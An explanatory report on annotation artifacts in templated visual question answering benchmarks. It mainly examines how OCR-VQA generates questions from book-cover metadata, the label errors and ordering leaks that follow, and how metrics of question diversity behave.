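# Annotation artifacts in templated visual question answering benchmarks

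## Visual question answering, question templates and annotation artifacts

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and reference answers. People wrote the questions in some benchmarks, but in many others a program generated them by filling gaps in a few template sentences with existing data about each image. OCR-VQA, a set of about a million questions on book covers, was largely generated this way. It is still in use, and *DatBench* (2026), an evaluation suite from the company DatologyAI, includes it among 33 datasets. Generating questions with a program makes large test sets cheaper to build, but it can also leave annotation artifacts, which are regularities in the questions and answers that let a model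 score points without using the image.

### The task and its scoring

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of open-ended visual question answering. Crowd workers, told to stump a "smart robot", wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 cartoon scenes. Other workers supplied ten answers to each question. About 89% of the answers for photographs were a single word, which makes automatic scoring possible.

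Under exact match, the simplest metric, a model's answer counts as correct only if it is the same string as the reference. Agrawal and colleagues first normalized both strings (lower case, digits for number words, no punctuation or articles) and then gave partial credit by consensus. If n of the ten people gave the model's answer, the model scores min(n/3, 1), so it gets two thirds of a point for matching two people and a full point for matching three or more.

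Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, found problems with both scoring rules. Exact match penalizes answering "dog" instead of "dogs" as heavily as answering "zebra". The consensus rule is too lenient. On more than 13% of the yes/no questions, enough people had given each answer that "yes" and "no" both received full marks. A system that always answered "yes" scored 71% on the yes/no questions, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. The score for guessing therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

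In a multiple-choice question with N options, random guessing is correct 1/N of the time on average, and the options themselves may reveal the answer. Agrawal and colleagues used 18 options per question, including wrong answers from people who had not seen the image. Kafle and Kanan still objected that the format lets a system see the correct answer. When *DatBench* removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions on science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

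Measurements need some tolerance, since exact match would treat 3.9 metres and 40 metres as equally wrong answers to a true 4. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, met this problem in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of over 5,000 questions on videos of indoor spaces, and introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA):

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1( |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ), summed over θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

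Here y is the reference, ŷ is the prediction, and 1(…) equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of ten increasingly strict error thresholds that the prediction meets. A prediction of 4.9 metres for a true value of 4 metres has a relative error of 0.225 and meets six thresholds, so it scores 0.6. The same formula is used for counts, so a wrong count can get partial credit. For example, answering "2" when the room holds three chairs scores 0.4.

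### The terms, on one invented book cover

A bookseller's catalogue might list the title, author and genre of an imaginary cookbook, *Salt and Cedar* by Maren Holt, which has a pan of mussels on its cover. These entries are *metadata*, the catalogue or scene data stored with an image, which a program uses to generate questions and reference answers. A *template* is a fixed question sentence, sometimes with a *slot* that the program fills with a value. "What is the title of this book?" has no slot, while "Is this book related to {genre}?" has one. For this cookbook, the metadata gives the answer "yes" if the slot is filled with "cooking" and "no" if it is filled with "travel".

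The *answer type* is the kind of answer a question calls for. The genre question above calls for yes/no, the title question for free text, "What type of book is this?" for a category, and a question about the edition for a number.

Suppose the catalogue has 32 genres. Half of the yes/no genre questions name the book's own genre, and the other half name one drawn uniformly from the other 31. A *guessing baseline* is the score from always giving the most common answer. Over the whole set it is 50%, because "yes" and "no" are equally common. But if cookbooks make up 10% of the catalogue, "cooking" fills the slot in 10% of the "yes" questions and only about 3% of the "no" questions, so the answer to "Is this book related to cooking?" is "yes" about 78% of the time. For a genre with 1% of the books, the answer is "yes" about 24% of the time. A guessing baseline computed separately for each slot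 value is therefore about 78% for cooking and 76% for the rarer genre.

That tilt is an *annotation artifact*, a regularity left over from building a dataset that lets a model predict the answer without using the skill being tested. Nobody planned it, and every question about *Salt and Cedar* still has a correct answer.

Three more terms relate to detecting such a tilt. A *question-only model* learns to answer from the question text alone. Trained on enough of these questions, it would learn which genres go with "yes". A *blind score* is a model's score when the tester withholds the image or video. The *vision-blind gap* is the score with the image or video minus the blind score, so a model that gets 85% with the covers and 70% without them has a gap of 15 points.

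Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use *non-visual shortcut* for any pattern that makes the image unnecessary for answering a question meant to test vision. They distinguish statistical shortcuts, such as the genre tilt, from knowledge-based ones, which rely on what a language model learned in its general training. "What type of book is {title}?" would allow a knowledge-based shortcut if the title were that of a famous cookbook, because a model that had read about the book could answer without seeing its cover. *Same-generator training data* consists of training questions produced by the same templates and procedure as the test questions, in this example by running the same program on other books from the same catalogue. The training set would have the same genre tilt, so a model could learn it without seeing any test questions.

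### Why benchmark makers use templates

The most obvious reason to generate questions from templates is cost. Agrawal and colleagues needed about ten million human answers for some 760,000 questions. With a program, most of the expense is in writing the patterns and obtaining the metadata, and further questions are nearly free. Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the 22 million questions in *GQA*, which are about real photographs, from 524 patterns. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) generated about a million questions for *CLEVR*, 853,554 of them distinct, from 90 families of related questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. The reference answers come from the metadata, so nobody has to look at each image and answer.

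Templates also let a benchmark's makers control what the questions test. Johnson and colleagues complained that nobody could tell whether a wrong answer on existing benchmarks came from poor recognition, poor reasoning or a gap in common sense. In their dataset, each question comes with a list of the operations needed to answer it, such as filtering objects by colour and then counting them. Their program could also reject bad questions, such as one about "the cube" to the right of the sphere in a scene with several such cubes.

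Templates also let designers control the answers, and Johnson and colleagues used this to counter guessing by keeping the answers in each question family close to evenly spread. Their question-only model then did no better than chance on questions about a single attribute (about 50% for the two sizes, 12.5% for the eight colours and 33.3% for the three shapes). Templates therefore need not produce artifacts, and much depends on where the values come from and how the program samples them.

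Templated benchmarks draw on three sorts of data:

- **Catalogue fields:** Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues, in *OCR-VQA*, turned entries such as title, author and genre into questions about book covers.
- **Scene descriptions:** in CLEVR and GQA, a computer finds each answer by running a small program over a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in an image with their attributes and relations.
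- **3D scans:** for most VSI-Bench tasks, Yang and colleagues filled templates about counts, sizes, distances and directions with data from existing scans of rooms.

### Where the term "annotation artifact" comes from

The term "annotation artifacts" became common in research on text. In natural language inference, a system labels whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

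Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

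The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, they used "nobody" or "no". For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral sentence they often added a purpose. The worked example in their instructions used some of the same patterns. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. On SNLI, the strongest full model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Sentences that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may be harder for other reasons too, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure only reliance on artifacts, but it is hard to explain without them.

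SNLI's premises were originally image captions, so *Visual Entailment* (2019) could replace each caption with its photograph and keep the hypotheses. A model given only the hypothesis scored about 67% on the three-label task, and one also given the photograph scored about 71%. The same pattern had appeared earlier in VQA, where the best question-only model of Agrawal and colleagues scored 50.39% on open-ended questions and adding the image raised the score to 57.75%.

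Artifacts can arise without careless crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports hypothesis-only artifacts in data that language models wrote. A template removes the writer's habits of phrasing, but a skewed catalogue or a careless sampling rule can still make slot values predictive of answers, just as workers' fondness for "nobody" made that word predictive of a label.

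### Questions too alike, answers too predictable, answers wrong

Critics of templated benchmarks complain that the questions are too alike, that the answers are too predictable, and that some of the answers are wrong. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a benchmark can have any one of these faults without the others.

The template "What is the title of this book?" reads the same on every cover in OCR-VQA, but the 207,572 covers have 203,471 different titles. Even if every repeat belonged to a single title, always giving that title would be right on fewer than 2% of the covers. The repeated wording therefore gives a model very little help in guessing, though it does limit what the benchmark tests, because a model that reads titles well may fail on any other request. Kafle and Kanan describe a similar case in SHAPES, a small set of coloured figures that repeats the same 244 yes/no questions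 on all 64 images, and they call it free of bias. That may be too generous, since one of their sample questions, "Is there a blue shape red?", hardly needs an image.

Even varied questions can have predictable answers. People wrote the questions in Agrawal and colleagues' dataset, and the questions vary widely, but "What color are the trees?" still appears 73 times, and the majority answer is green in 70 of those cases. Rewording questions does not fix this, since ten ways of asking whether *Salt and Cedar* is about cooking would all have the same 78% tilt towards "yes".

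Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts skew the sample as a whole but do not make any particular example incorrect. POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not there, has the opposite problem. Its answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", but some are wrong. All its questions use one template, "Is there a {object} in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel its 500 photographs. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first on POPE's main measure, averaged over its three versions, fell to tenth.

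Such errors often arise when benchmark makers reuse data collected for another purpose. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that some SNLI labels no longer fit once photographs replaced the captions, so researchers had to re-annotate the neutral examples in one dataset built this way. VSI-Bench inherited errors from its 3D scans. According to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of that benchmark, the scan annotations miss objects that are plainly visible in the video and distort the sizes of others. VSI-Bench also has predictable answers, with "2" correct for 53% of its counting questions. New measurements would correct the annotation errors, but the questions would also have to be chosen differently to make the answers less predictable.

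Correcting errors in a benchmark can unbalance its answers. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's labels and dropped the ambiguous cases, "no" was the right answer to about 57% of the remaining questions, up from exactly half.

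## How OCR-VQA makes a million questions from book metadata

When Mishra and colleagues introduced OCR-VQA in 2019, most work on visual question answering concerned objects and scenes and ignored any text in the picture. Their motivating example was a visually impaired person who picks up a book in a library and asks an assistant who wrote it. To answer, the assistant has to use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the cover, then work out which piece of text is the author's name. Training and testing such a system requires many covers with known answers, and a suitable collection already existed.

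### The four stages of construction

Iwana, Rizvi and colleagues gathered the covers from Amazon for *Judging a Book by its Cover* (2016), which tested whether a neural network could tell a book's genre from its cover design. Each book came with a title, an author and one of 32 top-level Amazon categories, such as "Travel" or "Cookbooks, Food & Wine". The collection had 137,788 books in the 2016 paper. OCR-VQA uses all 207,572 books in a later version, which is described in the collection's online documentation, *book dataset*.

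In the second stage, Mishra and colleagues wrote template questions about the title, author, genre, year and edition, and took the reference answers from the metadata. The catalogue has no field for year or edition, so those answers presumably come from titles such as "Award-Winning Quilts 2012 Calendar". Almost every cover shows a title and author, but few show a year or edition. The genre is usually not printed, and Mishra and colleagues expected a system to infer it from the artwork and wording.

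Mishra and colleagues then had human annotators paraphrase the templates to add some of the variety of natural language. "Who is the author of this book?" became "Who wrote this book?", and "Which year's calendar is this?" became "What is the year printed on this calendar?" For each image, the program chose at random between the template and the paraphrase. The paraphrases are also a small, fixed set of sentences, because the annotators didn't write new questions for each cover.

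The last stage randomly split the images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. All the questions about a book stay in the same split, so the test covers do not appear in training. The training set does share its question wordings and 32 genres with the test set, and often the authors too, since the 207,572 books have only 117,378 authors.

OCR-VQA has 1,002,146 questions, or 4.83 per cover, with an average length of 6.46 words. It has 320,794 different answers, nearly all of them titles and authors, because the genres, years, editions, "Yes" and "No" can add only a few dozen.

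The copy of the dataset that many people download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, is missing 23 books. *Dataset Card for "OCR-VQA"* lists 166,022 books for training, 20,796 for testing and 20,731 for validation, a total of 207,549. A user called Qingyun lists the missing books in *Questions about ocr details and missing items in this dataset*. The gap is too small to affect any statistic discussed here.

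### What the data look like

A typical entry is the one for the *Robin Hood Cookbook*:

| Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the author of this book? | Elizabeth Driver |
| What is the title of this book? | Robin Hood Cookbook (Classic Canadian Cookbook Series) |
| What type of book is this? | Cookbooks, Food & Wine |
| Is this book related to Cookbooks, Food & Wine? | Yes |
| Is this book related to Law? | No |

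Public previews of the data on Hugging Face show 164 books in full, and 134 of them have these same five questions: one each about the author, title and genre, and two yes/no questions about genre, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". Thirteen books have no author question. The catalogue fields are visible for four of those thirteen, and the author field is empty in all four, even where the cover plainly names someone.

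The 164 books have 788 questions, an average of 4.80 each, which is close to the average for the whole dataset. Because 64 of the books are neighbours in order of catalogue number, they are not a random sample, and counts based on them are rough.

Eighteen of the 164 books lack one or both of the genre questions. Every book whose genre questions use the template wording ("Is this book related to {genre}?") has both, so the gaps occur only among books with paraphrased wording. Paraphrases appear for 26 of the 32 genres, but none appears for Calendars, Comics & Graphic Novels, Literature & Fiction, Mystery, Science & Math or Science Fiction. It looks as if those six never got a yes/no paraphrase, so the program had no "Yes" question to use when it picked the paraphrased wording for a book in one of them. *Chemistry For Dummies*, for example, has only "Is this a fitness book?", answered "No".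 The twelve books with only a "No" question all come from three of those six genres. Four books have only a "Yes" question, as would happen if the program drew one of the six as the wrong genre.

### "Yes" always comes before "No"

The previews of public copies of the data cover 164 books. Of these, 146 have both genre questions, and in all 146 the question answered "Yes" comes first, which is unlikely to be chance. Mishra and colleagues do not mention the order, and Qingyun's comparison with the original file would not have caught a change in the order, because the script compares the questions as unordered sets.

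The order matters only when the model sees a book's questions together in a single conversation. Training this way is convenient because the image needs processing only once. The model can then learn to answer "Yes" to the first genre question and "No" to the second, without using the cover or the wording of the question. This rule correctly answers 296 of the 308 yes/no questions in the previews. The other 12 come from books with only one yes/no question, whose answer is "No".

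A conversation also leaks the answer because "What type of book is this?" always comes before the yes/no questions. In training, the reference answer normally stays in the conversation, so if it is "Cookbooks, Food & Wine", the model can answer "Is this book related to Cookbooks, Food & Wine?" just by comparing two strings. At test time, the model's own answer may take the place of the reference answer, and a mistake about the genre is then likely to carry over into the next two answers.

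Whether this happens depends on how people package the data. *OCR Images*, a collection that includes OCR-VQA questions, gives each question its own row and so loses the order. *ocr cleaned*, another collection of questions about text in images, treats all the questions on one image as a conversation and tells users to keep them together and in sequence. With OCR-VQA, following that advice would preserve the shortcut, though it is sensible for real dialogues, where one question may depend on another. Shuffling the genre questions for each book would remove the first leak, and asking every question separately would remove both.

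### Where the wrong answers come from

The previews contain several kinds of error, and each has a different source:

| Book | Genre in the catalogue | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mexico The Beautiful Cookbook* | Cookbooks, Food & Wine | Is this a recipe book? (asked twice) | Yes, then No |
| *Complete Dentures from Planning to Problem Solving* | Medical Books | Is this a pharmaceutical book? | Yes |
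| *Culinary Essentials* | Parenting & Relationships | Is this a child-care book? | Yes |
| *Juan Carlos: Steering Spain from Dictatorship to Democracy* | Health, Fitness & Dieting | Is this a fitness book? | Yes |
| *Shariah in American Courts* | Law | Is this book related to Politics & Social Sciences? | No |

For ten of the 146 books with both genre questions, the two questions ask the same thing, but one reference answer is "Yes" and the other is "No". The pair for *To Kill a Mockingbird* asks whether it is "a youngster related book", and the pair for *GeoServer Cookbook* asks whether it is related to Computers & Technology. A model that answers each question separately and consistently will get exactly one of each pair right, and the only way to get both right is to use the order of the questions.

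A simple explanation is that the program drew the genre for the "No" question from the full list without excluding the book's own genre. Mishra and colleagues do not describe how they chose these genres. If all 32 genres were equally likely, the draw would pick the book's own genre between four and five times in 146 books on average. The actual count is ten, and an even draw would produce ten or more only about 2% of the time.

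Splitting the books by wording makes the misfit clearer. The 76 books with template wording include two duplicates, compared with a predicted 2.4. The 70 with paraphrased wording include eight, compared with a predicted 2.2, or 2.7 if the program could draw only from the 26 genres that have a paraphrase. Drawing common genres more often would have produced more duplicates, but the previews suggest the program didn't do this, since Travel is the true genre of 18 books but is used in only one of the 158 "No" questions. Two genres sharing a paraphrase can't explain all the duplicates either, because the two in template wording repeat the full genre name. So the program almost certainly failed to exclude the true genre, which is enough to explain the duplicates in template wording. Something else seems to add more among the paraphrases, unless this small sample is unusual.

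Some of OCR-VQA's paraphrases are fair, such as "Is this a finance book?" for a category about money, but many change the category's meaning. "Medical Books" became "pharmaceutical book", and the answer in the previews is "Yes" for seven books, on dentures, genetics, neuroanatomy, emergency care for children, paediatric cardiology, hysterectomy and the online reputation of doctors. None of the seven titles is about drugs. "Health, Fitness & Dieting" was shortened to "fitness", so a textbook on stroke care counts as a fitness book. "Engineering & Transportation" became "transportation engineering", so *The Man in the White Suit*, a racing driver's memoir, counts as a work of transportation engineering.

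A model that understands the question and the cover will often answer "No" here and be marked wrong, unless it has learned from other OCR-VQA questions that "pharmaceutical" stands for "Medical Books". The paraphrases were supposed to make the questions more natural, but for these genres they give an advantage to models familiar with the dataset.

Some books in the catalogue have odd genre labels. The biography of King Juan Carlos sits under Health, Fitness & Dieting, and *From Grub Street to Fleet Street*, a history of English newspapers, sits under Crafts, Hobbies & Home. Amazon probably misfiled some of these books. Another reason is that when a book belonged to several categories, Iwana and colleagues kept one at random, and they corrected no labels afterwards. *Culinary Essentials* may well have had a more sensible category that was not picked.

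Keeping one category at random did little harm in the original project, which only needed a plausible label for each cover. For yes/no questions, a "Yes" only requires the recorded genre to be right, but a "No" requires the record to contain every genre the book belongs to, and the random draw discarded all but one by design. That is why the "No" for *Shariah in American Courts* is so doubtful, as is the "No" to "Is this a historical book?" for Henry Stanley's *In Darkest Africa*. Iwana and colleagues noticed that many of the biographies their network classed as History could reasonably count as both biography and history.

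Some covers don't match the catalogue, which causes errors in the title and author questions, whose answers are otherwise the most reliable. Amazon's titles often carry extra words. For example, the Juan Carlos entry ends in "(Text Only)", which is missing from the text recognized on its cover. Under exact match, a model that reads such a cover perfectly is marked wrong. Three of the 164 images are placeholders labelled as not the actual book cover, so they have no artwork from which to infer a genre. For *AAA Essential Dominican Republic*, the recognized text has "Budapest" twice and no mention of the Dominican Republic, so the image probably shows another book in the series.

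### DatBench's check of the labels

The previews show how errors arise, but there are too few previews to show how common errors are. In the largest check, DatologyAI's team examined 100,424 OCR-VQA questions, about a tenth of the dataset, for DatBench, which is described in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (January 2026). They first ran 27 vision-language models with between one and ten billion parameters and flagged every question that all 27 got wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then used the image, question and reference answer to judge whether the label was wrong, the question ambiguous or the image resolution too low. The team removed questions with any of these problems.

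All 27 models missed 6,068 questions. The judge removed 5,531 of them, or 5.5% of the total, and kept the other 537 as valid but hard. It attributed most of the shared failures to wrong reference answers, marking 5,245 questions with that problem. It also marked 3,506 as ambiguous and 547 as needing a sharper image, and some questions had more than one of these problems.

The same procedure removed 1.1% of TextVQA, which asks about text in everyday scenes, and two of the 5,349 questions in DocVQA, which asks about documents. It removed far more from some other datasets, including 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions.

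The 5.5% figure could overstate or understate the share of wrong labels. The DatologyAI team told the judge to mark a label as wrong when in doubt, because they had questions to spare and preferred losing a good one to keeping a bad one. This raises the figure. But the first step misses any wrong label that even one model agrees with, which lowers it. This is a bigger problem for yes/no questions, where a model that guesses will match a wrong label half the time, than for titles, where the 27 models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the catalogue. For example, the models will probably split on "Is this a pharmaceutical book?" for a cardiology textbook, so the wrong label is never examined.

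The repeated questions are the easiest yes/no errors to catch this way, since all 27 models may well classify a cookbook as a recipe book, but they can't account for most of the removals. If between 1 in 32 and 10 in 146 of the books with two genre questions have a duplicate, the test split would contain roughly 600 to 1,300 duplicates. The other 4,000 or more removals must have other causes, most likely mismatched titles and odd genres.

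### The 2019 baselines

Mishra and colleagues built a system from standard parts to show how hard the dataset was. It found up to five blocks of text on the cover and read them. For each block, it recorded the position, whether the text contained a person's name or a year, and any edition number. It also extracted features of the whole image with VGG-16, a network trained to recognize objects, and averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers representing word meanings) for all the text on the cover. Another network encoded the question. A small classifier then chose among a fixed set of outputs: one of the five blocks, one of the 32 genres, "Yes", "No", an edition or a year. To answer a title question, for example, the system picked a block and returned its text.

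| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text blocks | 42.0% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Text blocks and image | 41.5% |
| Text blocks, image and word vectors | 48.3% |

For the best version they also reported accuracy by question type:

| Question type | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 58.2% |
| Title | 48.5% |
| Year | 46.2% |
| Author | 42.9% |
| Edition | 42.5% |
| Genre | 22.0% |

The text-block features describe where each block is and whether it includes a person's name, but they contain no words from the cover apart from years and edition numbers. A system that scores 42.0% with them must often be finding the title or the author by layout, since the title tends to be a large block in a typical place and the author is a block with a name in it. This does use the image, but in a narrow way that might not carry over to posters or shop signs.

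How much the layout contributes is less clear. On author questions, Mishra and colleagues report 42.9% for their full system and 39.5% for one with the recognized text and name tags but no block features, so knowing where text was on the page added only 3.4 percentage points. They did not make this comparison for title questions, where position should matter more because there are no name tags to help.

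The 42.0% also includes yes/no questions, about which the block features provide almost no information. These make up 39% of the questions in the previews, so guessing on them would add nearly 20 points. If the text-block version did about as well as the full system on title and author questions, those added only about 18 points. Guessing may therefore account for close to half of the 42.0%.

The image-only result, 14.3%, is lower than the 20% or so that always answering "No" would score across all questions in the previews. Mishra and colleagues explain that image features help only with genre, but a classifier that also receives the question should at least learn to answer yes/no questions with "Yes" or "No". The result is therefore poor evidence that covers carry little information. Iwana and colleagues' network, which received only the cover and chose among 30 equally common genres, was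 right 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. The right genre was among its top three predictions 40.3% of the time. It did best on test-preparation books, at 68.9%, because their covers follow a formula, and worst on politics and social sciences, at 6.8%.

The accuracies by question type, weighted by the mix of questions in the previews, average about 46%, slightly below the reported 48.3%. The best text reader recovered only 53% of the words in titles. Mishra and colleagues raised this to 83% by correcting its output against a list of every title and author in the dataset, but they do not say clearly whether the final system used the corrected text. If it did, part of the title score came from having the possible answers in advance.

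The more serious gap is that OCR-VQA reports no question-only result. The paper that proposed the VQA task had included one four years earlier, so the test was familiar. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 58.2% score on yes/no questions came from the covers. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, and using the genre named in the question might add several points.

### A Vietnamese dataset on the same plan

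Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Vietnamese in *ViOCRVQA*. They collected covers and metadata from online bookshops and generated 123,781 questions about 28,282 images. The questions ask for the author, title, publisher, translator or genre.

The main difference is in how the questions are worded. Ten native speakers wrote more than 60 questions for each of the five fields, about 300 in all. The program picked one at random and joined it to the book's metadata, so nobody wrote a question for a particular cover. Pham and colleagues also cleaned the metadata first, removing punctuation, which was often inconsistent with the covers, and phrases such as "reprinted 2024" that don't appear on them. The same cleaning would have helped with OCR-VQA's titles.

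None of the five fields produces yes/no questions, so the dataset avoids the contradictory pairs and the doubtful "No" answers. But any imbalance in the catalogue carries over into the dataset. The 28,283 publisher questions cover only 176 publishers, an average of about 160 books each, so a large publisher may be easy to guess.

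## Measuring the variety of questions and answers

Mishra and colleagues paraphrased their templates to bring OCR-VQA closer to natural language. How well this appears to have worked depends heavily on the measure of variety, because the dataset has questions of ordinary length and more than 300,000 different answers, but only about 70 different questions.

### Question length

The mean question length is the total number of words divided by the number of questions. The five questions about the *Robin Hood Cookbook* have 7, 7, 6, 9 and 6 words, so their mean is 7.0 if "&" counts as a word and 6.8 if it doesn't. A program that counts every punctuation mark as a separate token gets 8.2.

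Published mean question lengths differ even for the same dataset. For VQA v2, a revised version of Agrawal and colleagues' dataset, *BinaryVQA* (2023) gives 5 words, *VQA-LOL* (2020) gives 6.1, *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) gives 6.29, and *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) gives 6.3. Because these figures vary by more than a word, a gap of half a word between two benchmarks means very little.

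The full distribution of question lengths is more useful than the mean. The known OCR-VQA wordings run from four words ("Who wrote this book?") to nine ("Is this book related to Cookbooks, Food & Wine?"), so a chart of their lengths would have a few tall bars and no tail. By contrast, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) reports that most questions in PoVisLE, a benchmark of hand-written questions about Polish language and culture, have between 12 and 25 tokens, with a long tail above that.

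Questions can also easily be made longer without adding much variety. The automatically generated questions in the two datasets from *All You May Need for VQA is Image Captions* average 7.8 and 8.3 words, partly because the generator tends to copy phrases from the captions. *VQA-LOL* combines simpler questions using logic, which raises the mean length to 12.25 words in one dataset and 15.17 in another. CLEVR's questions are mostly long, yet *Visual Entailment* counts only 87 different words across all of them.

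### How many different questions OCR-VQA has

A more direct measure is the number of distinct questions divided by the total number of questions. Suppose two books each have five template questions, which differ only in the genres named in the yes/no questions. The ten questions include seven distinct ones, or 70%. A third book with two new genres brings the share down to 9 out of 15, or 60%. The share falls this way as any set built from a fixed stock of sentences grows, so it is only comparable between datasets of similar size.

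Mishra and colleagues do not report this number for OCR-VQA, but it can be reconstructed from the known wordings. There are two ways of asking for the author, one for the title and two for the genre. "Is this book related to {genre}?" adds 32 more, one for each genre. If that question also had one paraphrase, the total would be 2 + 1 + 2 + 32 + 32 = 69, plus the questions about year and edition.

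Hugging Face's viewer counts 69 distinct questions in *OCR Images* and the same number in another repackaged copy. The exact match is partly luck, because not every genre seems to have a paraphrase and the 69 must also include the year and edition questions. Public previews show paraphrases for 27 genres, which are the 26 counted earlier and Science Fiction ("Is this a sci-fi book?"). Mishra and colleagues give three wordings of the year question and one of the edition question. The total is then 5 + 32 + 27 + 4 = 68, so one more paraphrase or edition question would bring it to 69.

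Both copies are derived from OCR-VQA and may leave out some of it. *Dataset Card for "OCR-VQA"* covers the full release but does not count distinct questions, so the true total could be a little higher. With 69 distinct questions among 1,002,146, the share is 0.007%, and each question appears about 14,500 times on average. Even with 100 distinct questions, the share would be only 0.01%.

### Counting templates instead of questions

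Slots can make a templated dataset look more varied than it is. About 85% of CLEVR's questions are distinct, although they all come from 90 question families. An auditor can correct for this by masking the slots, which means replacing each inserted value with a placeholder, and counting the distinct questions again. In OCR-VQA, masking turns the 32 "related to" questions into one template and most of the paraphrases into "Is this a {genre} book?" About 11 templates remain, covering only six things: the title, the author, the genre, whether a named genre applies, the year and the edition.

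Masking requires a list of the values that can fill each slot, which is easy to make for 32 genres but harder when the slots contain names or whole phrases. Masking also doesn't measure how often each template appears, and a benchmark with 50 templates is not very varied if one of them produces 95% of the questions.

A quicker check is to chart the questions' opening words. Agrawal and colleagues grouped their questions by the first four words, and many later papers plot the same grouping as concentric rings. In *DocVQA*, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar found that a large majority of the benchmark's questions start with "what is the", followed by words such as "date", "title" or "total".

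These charts depend on where the slot falls in the question. All 32 genres share the segment "Is this book related" because the genre comes after the fourth word. In "Is this a recipe book?" the genre is the fourth word, so each genre's paraphrase gets its own segment. A four-word chart would make OCR-VQA's paraphrases look much more varied than its templates, though both only swap one genre for another.

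Some papers count distinct bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) reports 257,900 for its own questions and 19,300 for OK-VQA, a dataset that tests outside knowledge. Its measure of "disparity", or how much the questions differ from one another, is almost the same for both, at 0.833 and 0.843. Bigram counts rise with dataset size and with every new name in a template slot, so they can grow a lot while the questions stay about as similar to one another.

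Kołos and colleagues report a type-token ratio of 0.850 (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) and take it as evidence of a diverse vocabulary. With 2,366 questions of 18.7 tokens each, a ratio of 0.850 over the whole benchmark would require about 37,600 different words. The ratio is almost certainly an average over single questions. If so, it shows only that a question rarely repeats its own words. The question "Who is the author of this book?" would score 1.0 however many times it appeared in the benchmark.

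### Measuring how similar the questions are

Self-BLEU measures how much each question overlaps with the others. It is based on BLEU, a score originally designed for machine translation, which checks how many of a sentence's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference sentences. With single words and pairs, and ignoring a penalty for short sentences, the formulas are:

BLEU-2(q) = √(p₁ × p₂)

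Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(qᵢ, all the other questions)

Here p₁ is the share of the question's words found in the references, and p₂ is the share of its word pairs. For example, a set might contain three six-word questions: "Is this book related to Law?", "Is this book related to Travel?" and "What type of book is this?" Five of the six words in the Law question appear in the others, as do four of its five word pairs, so it scores √(5/6 × 4/5) = 0.82. The Travel question gets the same score. The third question shares three words and one pair, so it scores √(3/6 × 1/5) = 0.32. The self-BLEU of the set is the average of the three scores, 0.65. Lower values mean more variety.

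A question scores 1 if the set contains even one other identical question. In a random sample of 5,000 OCR-VQA questions, practically every question would have a copy, so the self-BLEU would be about 1.00, the same as for a benchmark that repeated a single question throughout. Self-BLEU is therefore of little use for comparing highly repetitive datasets. It also rises with sample size, because a larger sample contains more possible matches.

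Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a question of n tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A model's perplexity depends on which questions it was trained on. A model trained on OCR-VQA would have very low perplexity on other OCR-VQA questions, because they follow the same templates, but high perplexity on questions written by people. Researchers usually want the second number, which reflects how closely the templates resemble human questions. Subject matter also affects this number, so a model trained on even a varied set of questions about books would have high perplexity on questions about invoices.

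Average embedding distance tries to compare meanings. A separate model turns each question into a list of numbers, z, scaled to length 1, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, calculate

diversity = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ zᵢ · zⱼ, summed over all pairs of questions

If three questions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their average similarity is 0.6 and their diversity is 0.4. Unlike self-BLEU, this measure scores two paraphrases as nearly identical even if they share few words.

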